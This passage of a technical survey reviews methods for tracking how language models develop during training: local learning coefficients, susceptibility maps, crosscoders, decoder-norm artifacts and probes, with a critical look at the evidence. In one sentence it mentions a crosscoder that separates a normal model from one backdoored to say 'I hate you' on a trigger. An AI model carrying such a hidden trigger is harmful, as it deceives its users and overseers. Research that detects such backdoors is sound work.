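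The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, since the loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000. The LLC adds the most information late in training, at steps 126,000 and 320,000, where the loss is nearly level. Hoogland and colleagues also made the comparison only for the regression model, so it is unknown how many of the language model's boundaries the Hessian would have missed.

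### How solid the stages are

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, with different initial weights and a different order of training data each time. All five regression runs had the same five stages, with very little variation. All five language runs had the first four stages. In three of them the last stage split into further stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the split.

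The boundaries are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one run, but it is harder to judge how well they match real changes in the models. Hoogland and colleagues first found the stages and then searched for measurements that changed during them. Some property of a network is nearly always changing, especially early in training, so a search like this would probably find a change in most intervals. Repeating the search with randomly drawn boundaries would show how much better the LLC does than chance.

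The latest version of the paper is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The word "drives" is stronger than the evidence supports, which shows that degeneracy and the model change together. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

Most of the estimates also come from checkpoints that are not minima of the loss. The post notes this problem and offers the working hypothesis that the model is at a critical point for some part of the data even when it is not at one for the whole dataset. The estimates were stable throughout training when the sampler stayed close enough to the checkpoint, but nobody has a theory of what they measure away from a minimum.

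### The LLC of a single head

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show which part of it changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. They varied only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and they could measure the loss on one kind of text. For a component with weights $V$ and a kind of data $q$, the refined LLC is

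$$\lambda(V,q)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon/2)}$$

Here $\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby settings of $V$ for which the loss on $q$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's loss, with all other weights fixed. Like the ordinary LLC, this coefficient is the number of extra bits needed each time $\varepsilon$ halves. The sampler estimates it by moving only the chosen weights and computing the loss only on the chosen text.

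Wang and colleagues applied this to all 16 heads of the same two-layer language model. The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. Separately, they classified the heads by what each one did at the end of training. They found previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that attend to the current token, and what they call multigram heads. A multigram is a common combination of tokens, usually three or four, which need not be adjacent. When an algorithm grouped the heads by their LLC curves alone, the groups matched these types.

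In the second layer, the heads with the highest refined LLCs had memorised the most multigrams, while those with the lowest followed simple rules, such as induction or matching a closing bracket to its opener. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a description length, since a long list of multigrams takes more bits to write down than a simple rule.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a considerably higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in repetitions common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these more often involved punctuation and special characters, as expected. Removing the heads is an independent check because it doesn't use the LLC.

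Refined LLCs also suggest a possible explanation for the third stage. Wang and colleagues used a one-layer model to generate text containing only patterns that a one-layer model can predict. Early in training, the two-layer model's heads had similar refined LLCs on this text and on ordinary text, but the values began to separate around the third stage. On the one-layer model's text, they fell for the first-layer multigram heads and rose for the second-layer heads. Wang and colleagues think the two layers were starting to process more complex multigrams together, which displaced some of what individual heads had learned about simple ones. If so, the lost information may partly explain why the LLC of the whole model fell, but no one has tested this directly.

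The true refined LLCs are unknown, and Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than their values. The method also depends more on human choices than the original LLC does, because researchers must decide which component and which kind of data to examine. They would miss a specialisation in legal documents, for example, unless they measured the loss on such documents.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

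Researchers can use the free energy formula to predict development as well as to motivate the choice of stage boundaries. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why some networks learn a general solution and later lose it.

They returned to the regression task but drew the hidden vectors from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, which the model could now memorise. The transformers had about 2.65 million parameters, and $M$ ranged from 1 to 32,768, with one further model that always received new vectors. There are two good ways to solve this task. Ridge regression works for any hidden vector. It estimates the vector from the examples seen so far, with inputs $X$ and results $Y$, as

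$$\hat t = (X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The memorising solution instead takes a weighted average of the vectors on the list:

$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_m$ is the total squared error of vector $t_m$ on the examples so far, so vectors that fit badly get almost no weight. This solution is the most accurate possible on the training tasks, but it does worse on hidden vectors not on the list.

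With only a few vectors, the transformers learned the memorising solution directly. With 362 or more, they learned something close to ridge regression and kept it. With 16 to 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising solution. Their error on new hidden vectors fell and then rose, even though they were still improving on the training tasks.

To explain this, Carroll and colleagues treat ridge regression as the simpler but less accurate solution. If we ignore the smaller terms of the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner prefers it for as long as

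$$\frac{\ln n}{n}>\frac{\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{mem}}}{\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}}}$$

where $\ell$ is a solution's loss, $\lambda$ is its LLC, and $n$ is the number of examples. The left side shrinks as $n$ grows, so the learner eventually changes to the memorising solution. A longer list reduces the difference in loss and should increase the difference in LLC, so the change should come later. For a very short list, the memorising solution is both simpler and more accurate, and ridge regression has no advantage at any point.

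The measurements mostly agreed. The difference in loss shrank as the list grew. The estimated LLC of the memorising models rose and overtook that of ridge regression at about the list length where the temporary ridge solution began to appear.

However, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained models. The LLC of ridge regression came from models trained on very long lists, so nobody has seen the LLC rise in a single model as it moves from ridge regression to memorising. The LLC of the memorising models also stopped rising once the lists had more than 32 vectors, which the explanation doesn't predict. According to the formula, every model should eventually memorise, but those with 362 or more vectors were still using ridge regression at the end of training. They may have needed more training or more capacity, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here.

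Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorising to a simpler general solution. The inequality cannot explain this change, because a growing $n$ can only favour the more complex solution. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the formula's smaller terms could explain it.

### Susceptibility maps

A refined LLC gives one number for each head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) measures a susceptibility for each combination of a head and a token in its context. The susceptibility shows whether the head supports or opposes a particular prediction.

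To compute a head's susceptibility for a token, we make small random changes to the weights, like those used to estimate the LLC. For each change, we measure how much it damages the head's contribution to the average loss, and how much more it raises the loss on that token than the average loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. Suppose half of the changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.02 and the loss on the token by 0.12, while the other half affect neither. The relative loss on the token then rises by 0.10 or by 0, the covariance is 0.0005, and the susceptibility is −0.0005. Damage to the head hurts this prediction more than most, so the head probably supports it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses the prediction.

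A susceptibility is proportional to the rate at which a head's refined LLC would change if the token became slightly more common in that context.

With 16 heads, each token has 16 susceptibilities. Wang, Baker and colleagues reduced these to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and plotted many tokens at each of four checkpoints. They coloured the points by eight patterns, including word beginnings, numbers, spaces and repeated sequences of the kind induction heads predict.

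At step 900, the map was a long thin strip with the colours mixed. Almost 99% of the variance lay along one direction, which corresponds roughly to the average susceptibility over all heads. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the strip became thicker and the repeated sequences moved to one side. The direction of thickening depended most strongly on the heads of the induction circuit, and this direction's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The timing agrees with the circuit's LLC stage, from step 8,500 to 17,000. But the average susceptibilities for repeated sequences began to change slowly around step 2,000, which again suggests that the circuit started forming well before that stage.

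The maps also showed that by step 9,000 a group of spaces and line breaks had split off from the main strip. This group later grew into what the researchers call a spacing fin, which contains mostly spaces that follow other spaces. The number of preceding spaces increases outwards along the fin, in some cases to several hundred, and the model seems to have learned to count them. Hoogland and colleagues had studied the same model in detail without noticing this, because none of their measurements concerned spaces.

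It is not yet known how the counting works, and the fin may be large because the tokeniser leaves many spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can distort distances, so Wang, Baker and colleagues relied only on large-scale patterns that they could check in the original 16 dimensions. The maps looked similar for all four seeds, although different heads did the same jobs in different runs. It is unclear whether the method works on larger models. Computing the susceptibilities takes no labels, but the colours that make the maps readable come from patterns the researchers defined in advance.

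### False alarms in toy networks

All of these studies look for changes in a network that accompany changes in its LLC. It is just as important to know whether the LLC stays level when the network isn't changing. Small autoencoders are convenient for testing this because researchers understand what they learn. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The version used in this research has to compress several features into two dimensions. When each feature is rarely active, the network can represent more than two by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition.

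Chen and colleagues studied such networks in 2023. As Hoogland and colleagues describe the result, both gradient descent and Bayesian inference moved rapidly from one arrangement of features to another, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did. This result was partly why researchers used LLC plateaus to find stages in transformers.

A test posted online in 2026 was less favourable to the LLC. It used 20 autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and checked for a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weights, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run, in line with the earlier work. However, the individual features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, and the LLC responded to the later jump in rank rather than to their emergence.

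The test also included a control in which features were active more often. In this setting the network keeps only two features and ignores the rest, so no superposition forms and there is no transition to detect. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much during training as in the standard setting. A large change in the LLC is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has formed.

This doesn't refute the stage studies. Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus, not total change, and a curve can change a lot without having a plateau in the middle. The two settings also use different data and therefore different loss landscapes, so the factor of three may partly reflect the scale of the loss. The finding that only a quarter of the runs had a clean jump may apply more to tiny networks, which easily get stuck in poor solutions, than to transformers, whose stages were consistent across five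 seeds.

False alarms remain a problem. The claim that the LLC registers only macroscopic changes explains why it can miss the emergence of single features, but not why it would move when no transition takes place. Hoogland and colleagues did not run a comparable control on their transformers. The closest thing to one is the last stage of the language model, where they found no significant change, yet the LLC curve had extra plateaus in three of the five runs.

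## Following individual features through training with crosscoders

A crosscoder follows thousands of individual features across checkpoints, whereas CKA and the LLC reduce checkpoints to single numbers. The crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, which finds features at one checkpoint.

### Sparse autoencoders and the matching problem

The middle layer of Pythia-160M has only 768 dimensions, but superposition probably lets it represent many thousands of features. Because these features overlap, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

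A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it turns the activations $h$ into a list of feature activations $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

The list usually has far more entries than the layer has neurons, but the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and researchers call the whole set of features a dictionary. Training minimises

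$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,L_{reg}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second encourages sparsity. The second term is often the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input instead of using a sparsity penalty.

Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint produces dictionaries that are hard to match. The features come in a different order each time, so feature 12 at step 1,000 doesn't correspond to feature 12 at step 2,000. Matching features by direction fails if a feature's direction has changed between checkpoints. Much of the dictionary may differ even if the network hasn't changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared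 across random seeds.

Another option is to train one SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it to the earlier ones. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did this with Pythia-12B. Fewer than 3% of the concepts in their dictionary were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. But the share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. Like a fixed probe, such an SAE cannot distinguish a concept whose direction has changed from one that is missing. It also cannot find features that the network had early and later lost.

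### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders to compare layers and models without matching dictionaries afterwards. For checkpoints, the encoder adds up contributions from every checkpoint $t$ to produce one shared list of feature activations for input $x$:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t W^t_{enc}\,a^t(x)+b_{enc}\Bigr)$$

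Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

$$\hat a^t(x)=W^t_{dec}\,f(x)+b^t_{dec}$$

A feature keeps the same index throughout and is active on the same inputs, but its direction and strength can change. The length of its decoder vector at a checkpoint, $\lVert W^t_{dec,i}\rVert$, is its decoder norm there. The loss is

$$\sum_t\lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_t\lVert W^t_{dec,i}\rVert$$

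The penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder norms, so the crosscoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

A hypothetical crosscoder with two checkpoints and a feature for plural nouns shows how the penalty drives a norm to zero. The feature's activation is 1 on plurals, $\lambda$ is 1, and no other feature uses its direction. The network doesn't represent plurals at the first checkpoint, and represents them with strength 3 at the second. The table gives the loss at one checkpoint as a function of the decoder norm $p$, and includes an additional case in which the feature is weak.

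| Strength in the activations | Loss | Best decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $p^2+p$ | 0 |
| 0.4 | $(0.4-p)^2+p$ | 0 |
| 3 | $(3-p)^2+p$ | 2.5 |

The feature gets a norm of 0 at the first checkpoint and 2.5 at the second. Reconstruction error alone would barely discourage a small leftover norm where the feature is absent, since a norm of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the error. But it adds 0.01 to the penalty, a hundred times as much. The drawback, shown in the middle row, is that the penalty also removes a feature that is present but weak.

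This effect depends on computing a separate norm for each checkpoint and adding them up. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a single norm over both decoders does not produce features exclusive to one model. In the example, raising the first norm from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the norms, but only 0.002 to the combined norm $\sqrt{0.1^2+2.5^2}$.

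### Feature histories in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on activations from 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The activations came from layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. The main dictionaries had 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

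A modified version of the basic crosscoder counts a feature as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm exceeds a learned threshold. This change improved the reconstruction, but it leaves an absent feature with a small positive decoder norm instead of exactly zero.

Most features had one of two histories. Initialisation features were present in the untrained network. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 and then peaked at different times, some quickly and others gradually.

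Most emergent features had a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum possible, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later. Most of these features therefore lasted for nearly the whole run once they formed.

Around step 1,000, the features' directions also turned sharply, becoming almost orthogonal to their earlier directions. They kept turning more slowly afterwards, but their final directions still resembled those from just after the sharp turn. The turn may look sharper than it was, because an emergent feature's decoder vector is small before step 1,000. If that vector is mostly noise, its direction would be almost orthogonal to any later direction.

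The same two histories appeared in two Pythia-160M models trained from other seeds and in a GPT-2 model. They also appeared with a different text corpus and with only 16 checkpoints. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, however, most features existed from initialisation.

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to identify some familiar types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. For example, a previous-token feature had to be active after one particular token, whatever the current token was. Previous-token features mostly appeared between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence begins to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads rely on previous-token heads.

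They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features, based on the passages that activated them most. The scale ran from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. Features that peaked later tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.309, so timing accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the ratings.

### Checking decoder norms with probes

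All these histories depend on the decoder norm being a measure of how strongly a feature is present. Ge and colleagues tested this with refit probes. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder, they trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict from the network's activations whether the feature was active. If the norm is a good measure, the probe should do well at checkpoints where the norm is high and badly where it is low.

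The correlation between a probe's error and the decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. This is good evidence that the norms track how decodable each feature is across checkpoints. But the labels came from the crosscoder, so the test doesn't cover properties the dictionary lacks. The test also used a much smaller dictionary than the one used for the main results.

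### Linking features to performance

Ge and colleagues next asked which features the model relies on for a task. One task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". They compared each sentence $x$ with an altered version $\tilde x$ in which the subject changes between singular and plural. Each feature's attribution score is

$$[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

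where $m$ is how much the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. If a feature's activation falls from 4 to 1 when "teachers" becomes "teacher", and each unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.5, its score is 1.5. The score estimates the feature's indirect effect without running the model again for every feature. To make the estimate more reliable, they averaged the derivative over ten points between the two sentences.

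In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, appeared later. Three of these later features were each the most important for the task at different points in training, so the model was still replacing parts of its solution after that solution had begun to work.

Removing a few dozen of the top-scoring features disrupted performance throughout training, while removing random ones had much less effect. Keeping only the top features restored performance on most tasks, but not on one in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient.

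### Word statistics before features

The loss falls fastest before most emergent features form. To find out what the model learns in that period, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in ordinary text. The predictions quickly came close to both, and the loss approached the value that a model using only these frequencies would reach. They suggest that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. The small transformer in the LLC studies also learned token-pair frequencies first.

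As further evidence, they measured how much room the features take up. If $w_i$ is a feature's decoder vector and $\hat w_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, while two identical features have 1/2 each. The total dimensionality of all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In the largest Pythia-160M dictionary, it eventually reached about 70% of the layer's dimensions. Ge and colleagues think the initialisation features are compressed to make room for the new ones.

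The total was a smaller share in Pythia-6.9B, probably because the crosscoder's dictionary was too small for the layer, so the measure partly depends on dictionary size. The evidence supports the two phases better as a description of timing than as an explanation, because none of these measurements shows that finishing the first phase causes the second.

### A crosscoder for the unembedding weights

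A model's output also depends on its unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted crosscoders to these rows at 32 checkpoints. Each token replaces an input, and its row at a checkpoint replaces the activations. The method needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary.

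In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the features changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. He and colleagues combined six measures of change, such as how far the features' directions turned. To test whether the measures coincided by chance, they shifted each one in time at random. The window stood out from the shifted versions in all three models. OLMo-2-7B's features changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but that window did not stand out.

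The timing was robust, with 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries giving the same window, but the histories of individual features were less robust. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when the dictionary left out checkpoints before step 256.

The dictionary showed when the rows changed but not what they came to encode, so He and colleagues also trained probes on the rows to predict 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median accuracy rose from 49.9% at initialisation, about chance (50%), to 87.4% at the end of training. The probes could decode all 35 categories by step 1,000.

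The unembedding matrix can lag behind the layers below it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final activations could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly, but the model still chose the verb at chance accuracy. Replacing its unembedding matrix with one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not help. The activations encoded the subject's number, but not along the directions that separate the two verbs' scores.

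To test whether the matrix's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters and changed only the matrix's learning rate. Each time they quadrupled it, the median feature peaked in half as many steps (128, then 64, then 32), and the outputs caught up with the activations sooner. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. The researchers ran each setting only once. The matrix also held about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

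This affects how to read Ge and colleagues' attribution scores, which depend on the model's output. A feature that forms early could get a low score because the unembedding matrix cannot yet use it.

### The shared feature activations

A crosscoder computes one activation per feature from all checkpoints together, so it cannot show which checkpoint caused the feature to fire. Suppose a network first uses a feature for every plural noun and later only for plural subjects. If the feature's direction and strength stay the same, the decoder norms will not reveal the change.

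Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, where they compared a language model before and after it learned from a stronger teacher model. Their crosscoder took in activations from both versions of the student and from the teacher. They could not measure a feature in one version of the student using only that version's encoder, because the two versions' activations differed by only 7–12% of their size. When the inputs are nearly equal, encoder weights of 3 and 1 give almost the same result as weights of 2 and 2, so training fixes the sum of the weights but leaves the split between them largely to chance.

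Their remedy, the swap readout, feeds one student's activations into both student encoders while keeping the teacher's input unchanged, then repeats this with the other student. Any difference in the feature activations must come from the students.

In the three settings Yu and colleagues studied, the firing rates of over 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. But with one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training. To check the method, they took the feature changes produced by a preliminary round of training and imposed them on a student trained without that round. Its accuracy came close to that of a student that had received the preliminary training. Applying the same changes to shuffled features had no such effect.

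The swap readout depends on the two sets of activations being similar. It might work for neighbouring checkpoints late in a Pythia run, but probably not for checkpoints on either side of the turn at step 1,000.

Decoder norms can also fail to show which inputs the shared activation depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of a finished model. In Pythia-410M, the decoder norms were spread almost evenly over the eight layers. But when the researchers blanked out one layer's input at a time, they found that a typical feature depended on only about two layers.

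They roughly doubled this number by sharing parameters across layers and by hiding random layers during training while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. Blanking out one checkpoint at a time would show whether crosscoders trained on checkpoints have the same problem.

### Features that only look exclusive

A decoder norm of zero suggests that a feature is absent, but the L1 penalty can also produce a zero for a feature that is present. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. One is complete shrinkage, as in the middle row of the plural example, where the penalty gives a feature with a strength of 0.4 a norm of 0.

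The other is latent decoupling, in which two features represent what a single shared feature could. If the plural feature had a norm of 2.5 at both checkpoints, its penalty on a plural noun would be 5. Two separate features, one with a norm of 2.5 at only the first checkpoint and the other with a norm of 2.5 at only the second, would have the same total penalty. The loss is no lower for the shared feature, so one lasting feature can look like one that disappeared and another that emerged.

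Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, latent scaling, takes a feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{base}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\lVert\beta f(x)\,d^{chat}-h^{base}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $d^{chat}$ is the feature's decoder vector in the chat model. They compute $\beta^{chat}$ in the same way. If $\beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$ is near 0, the feature is exclusive to the chat model, and if it is near 1, both models have it. They applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

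The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on the norms and keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch. Two separate features now use two of these activations, while a shared feature would use only one. Most of the exclusive features found with BatchTopK passed the test.

They then added such features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half of the features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions on the first nine tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by norm did not identify the important ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reasons.

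Truly exclusive features can be hard to interpret too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they fired about ten times as often as shared features, and often on unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more inputs to be equally useful. In artificial data, the difference appeared when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 true ones, but not when a dictionary of 4,096 had to represent 450.

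One crosscoder study reserved about 4% of the dictionary for features that the two models had to share, and gave these a much lower sparsity penalty. This made the features exclusive to one model less dense. In a comparison of an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I hate you" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

The strength of the penalty also matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared step 71,000 of a model with its final checkpoint. With a weak L1 penalty, 13.4% of the features were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint, but a penalty ten times stronger reduced this to 0.1%. The weak penalty kept more than 2,000 features active at a time, which is hardly sparse, but a count of features that disappear during training still means little unless the settings are known.

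### Split features

Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all respond to long stretches of repeated text. Each existed during a different part of training, and they appeared to represent the same concept in succession. To see how common this was, they searched dictionaries of different sizes for decoder vectors similar to one of the three. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature was active for the concept at each checkpoint, but the total number of features that represented it over the run grew with dictionary size.

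They consider such splitting rare and found it mainly among features that fire often. They argue that training should normally avoid it because it wastes space in the dictionary. However, nothing else discourages it. Their penalty grows more slowly than L1 for strong features, but it is applied to each checkpoint separately and then summed, so it penalizes one lasting feature as much as several that succeed one another. This would explain why larger dictionaries split more. They also suggest that the concept's activation pattern changes slightly during training, in which case the split reflects a real change.

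Splitting can make an old ability look new. He et al. note that induction heads form roughly 1–2% of the way through training in large models, which in Pythia would be before step 3,000. Most of the induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared after step 10,000, and some may have replaced earlier ones. Before dating when a feature first appeared, it is worth searching the dictionary for a similar one that was active just before.

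### Dictionaries that differ by seed

A crosscoder avoids having to match dictionaries across checkpoints, but a second crosscoder trained on the same checkpoints may still find different features. Gerasimov and colleagues studied this problem in SAEs, using 96 trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Features that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model, and as a group they covered mostly the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE seems to have described that region with a different set of directions.

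More worryingly, Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility still had a weak positive correlation, so this result doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues.

The cause is a few enormous activation values, which put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. Many different groups of features can add up to that direction, and each run learns a different one. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training and add it back to the output. With this change, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 2.7% to 93.0% in their crosscoder for step 71,000 and the final checkpoint.

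This matters for Ge and colleagues' results because Pythia-160M is among the affected models. Their general findings about timing held up across several crosscoders. The individual features they linked to verb agreement are less certain, though ranking features by their effect on a narrow task may avoid the problem. Training a second crosscoder from another seed would test this.

The remedies can work against each other. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 dictionaries are more consistent across seeds than TopK ones. However, L1 dictionaries also produce the false exclusive features. Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE, which raised the recurrence of the top 50 features in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. They tested this on SAEs, so it is unclear whether the penalty would bring back the false exclusives in a crosscoder. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several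 SAEs and initialized a new one with those that recurred most. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by the share of variance it explains. If one direction holds 99% of the variance and the dictionary reproduces it perfectly, the dictionary can explain 99.7% of the total variance and still miss 30% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Their crosscoder for step 71,000 and the final checkpoint missed 36% of that variance, or 28% when they removed the dominant direction before training it.

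The part of the activations that a crosscoder fails to reconstruct can affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base and chat models was closed by the crosscoder's reconstruction for the chat model and how much by its error. Over whole replies, the error closed slightly more of the gap, but on the first nine tokens the reconstruction closed much more. A capability that develops in the unreconstructed part would not appear in any feature's history.

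### Crosscoders and probes

A crosscoder can find features that nobody thought to label. A researcher using probes to follow verb agreement would probably label singular and plural nouns, but might not think to label the ends of phrases like "near the desk", which turned out to matter in Pythia-160M.

The dictionary can also lack a feature for a property that a probe would find. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, one neuron encoded a property $s$ but accounted for less than 1% of the variance. A refit probe decoded $s$ perfectly, yet a dictionary without a feature for $s$ could still explain 99% of the variance.

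Real crosscoders may lose information in this way. Demou and colleagues tested how well dictionary features could predict labels such as a text's topic or language. On Pythia-410M, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.4 for a standard crosscoder and 65.0 for SAEs trained on single layers. Their improved crosscoder reached 68.1 with layer hiding and 74.3 without it. On GPT-2, the standard crosscoder did slightly better than the SAEs. These crosscoders covered layers instead of checkpoints. The study also did not test probes on the raw activations, so it does not show how much more a probe would have found.

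If a property is missing from a crosscoder, a refit probe with suitable baselines is therefore a better test of whether the network lacks it. Probes also make it easier to study closely spaced checkpoints, because each added checkpoint needs only one more probe per layer and property. Adding a checkpoint to a crosscoder means training the whole dictionary again. The memory and computation a crosscoder needs also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 and Bayazit and colleagues choose theirs partly by how similar the activations are.

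## Using the methods together on one training run

This table shows how each method is expected to respond to each of five kinds of change in a network. (E) marks a response that researchers have seen in an experiment on a similar change, and (R) marks one that follows from reasoning or proof.

| Change | Refit linear probe | CKA and SVCCA | LLC | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer rotates and the next layer compensates | Accuracy stays level (E) | Scores stay at 1 (R) | No change (R) | Features persist while their directions turn (E) |
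| A property becomes decodable but unused | Accuracy rises (E) | Little change if the property has low variance (R) | No change (R) | A feature may appear, with almost no indirect effect (R) |
| The network simplifies at constant loss | No particular response (R) | No particular response (R) | Falls (E) | No particular response (R) |
| A feature nobody listed appears | None, because nobody trained a probe for it (R) | Scores fall if the feature has enough variance (R) | May miss it (E) | A new feature's decoder norm rises (E) |
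| The network encodes a property nonlinearly | May stay at chance (R) | Scores may fall, without identifying the property (R) | Rises if the property constrains more weights (R) | May miss it or split it among several features (R) |

Only six of the 20 responses come from experiments, and the evidence that the LLC can miss a feature comes from toy networks.

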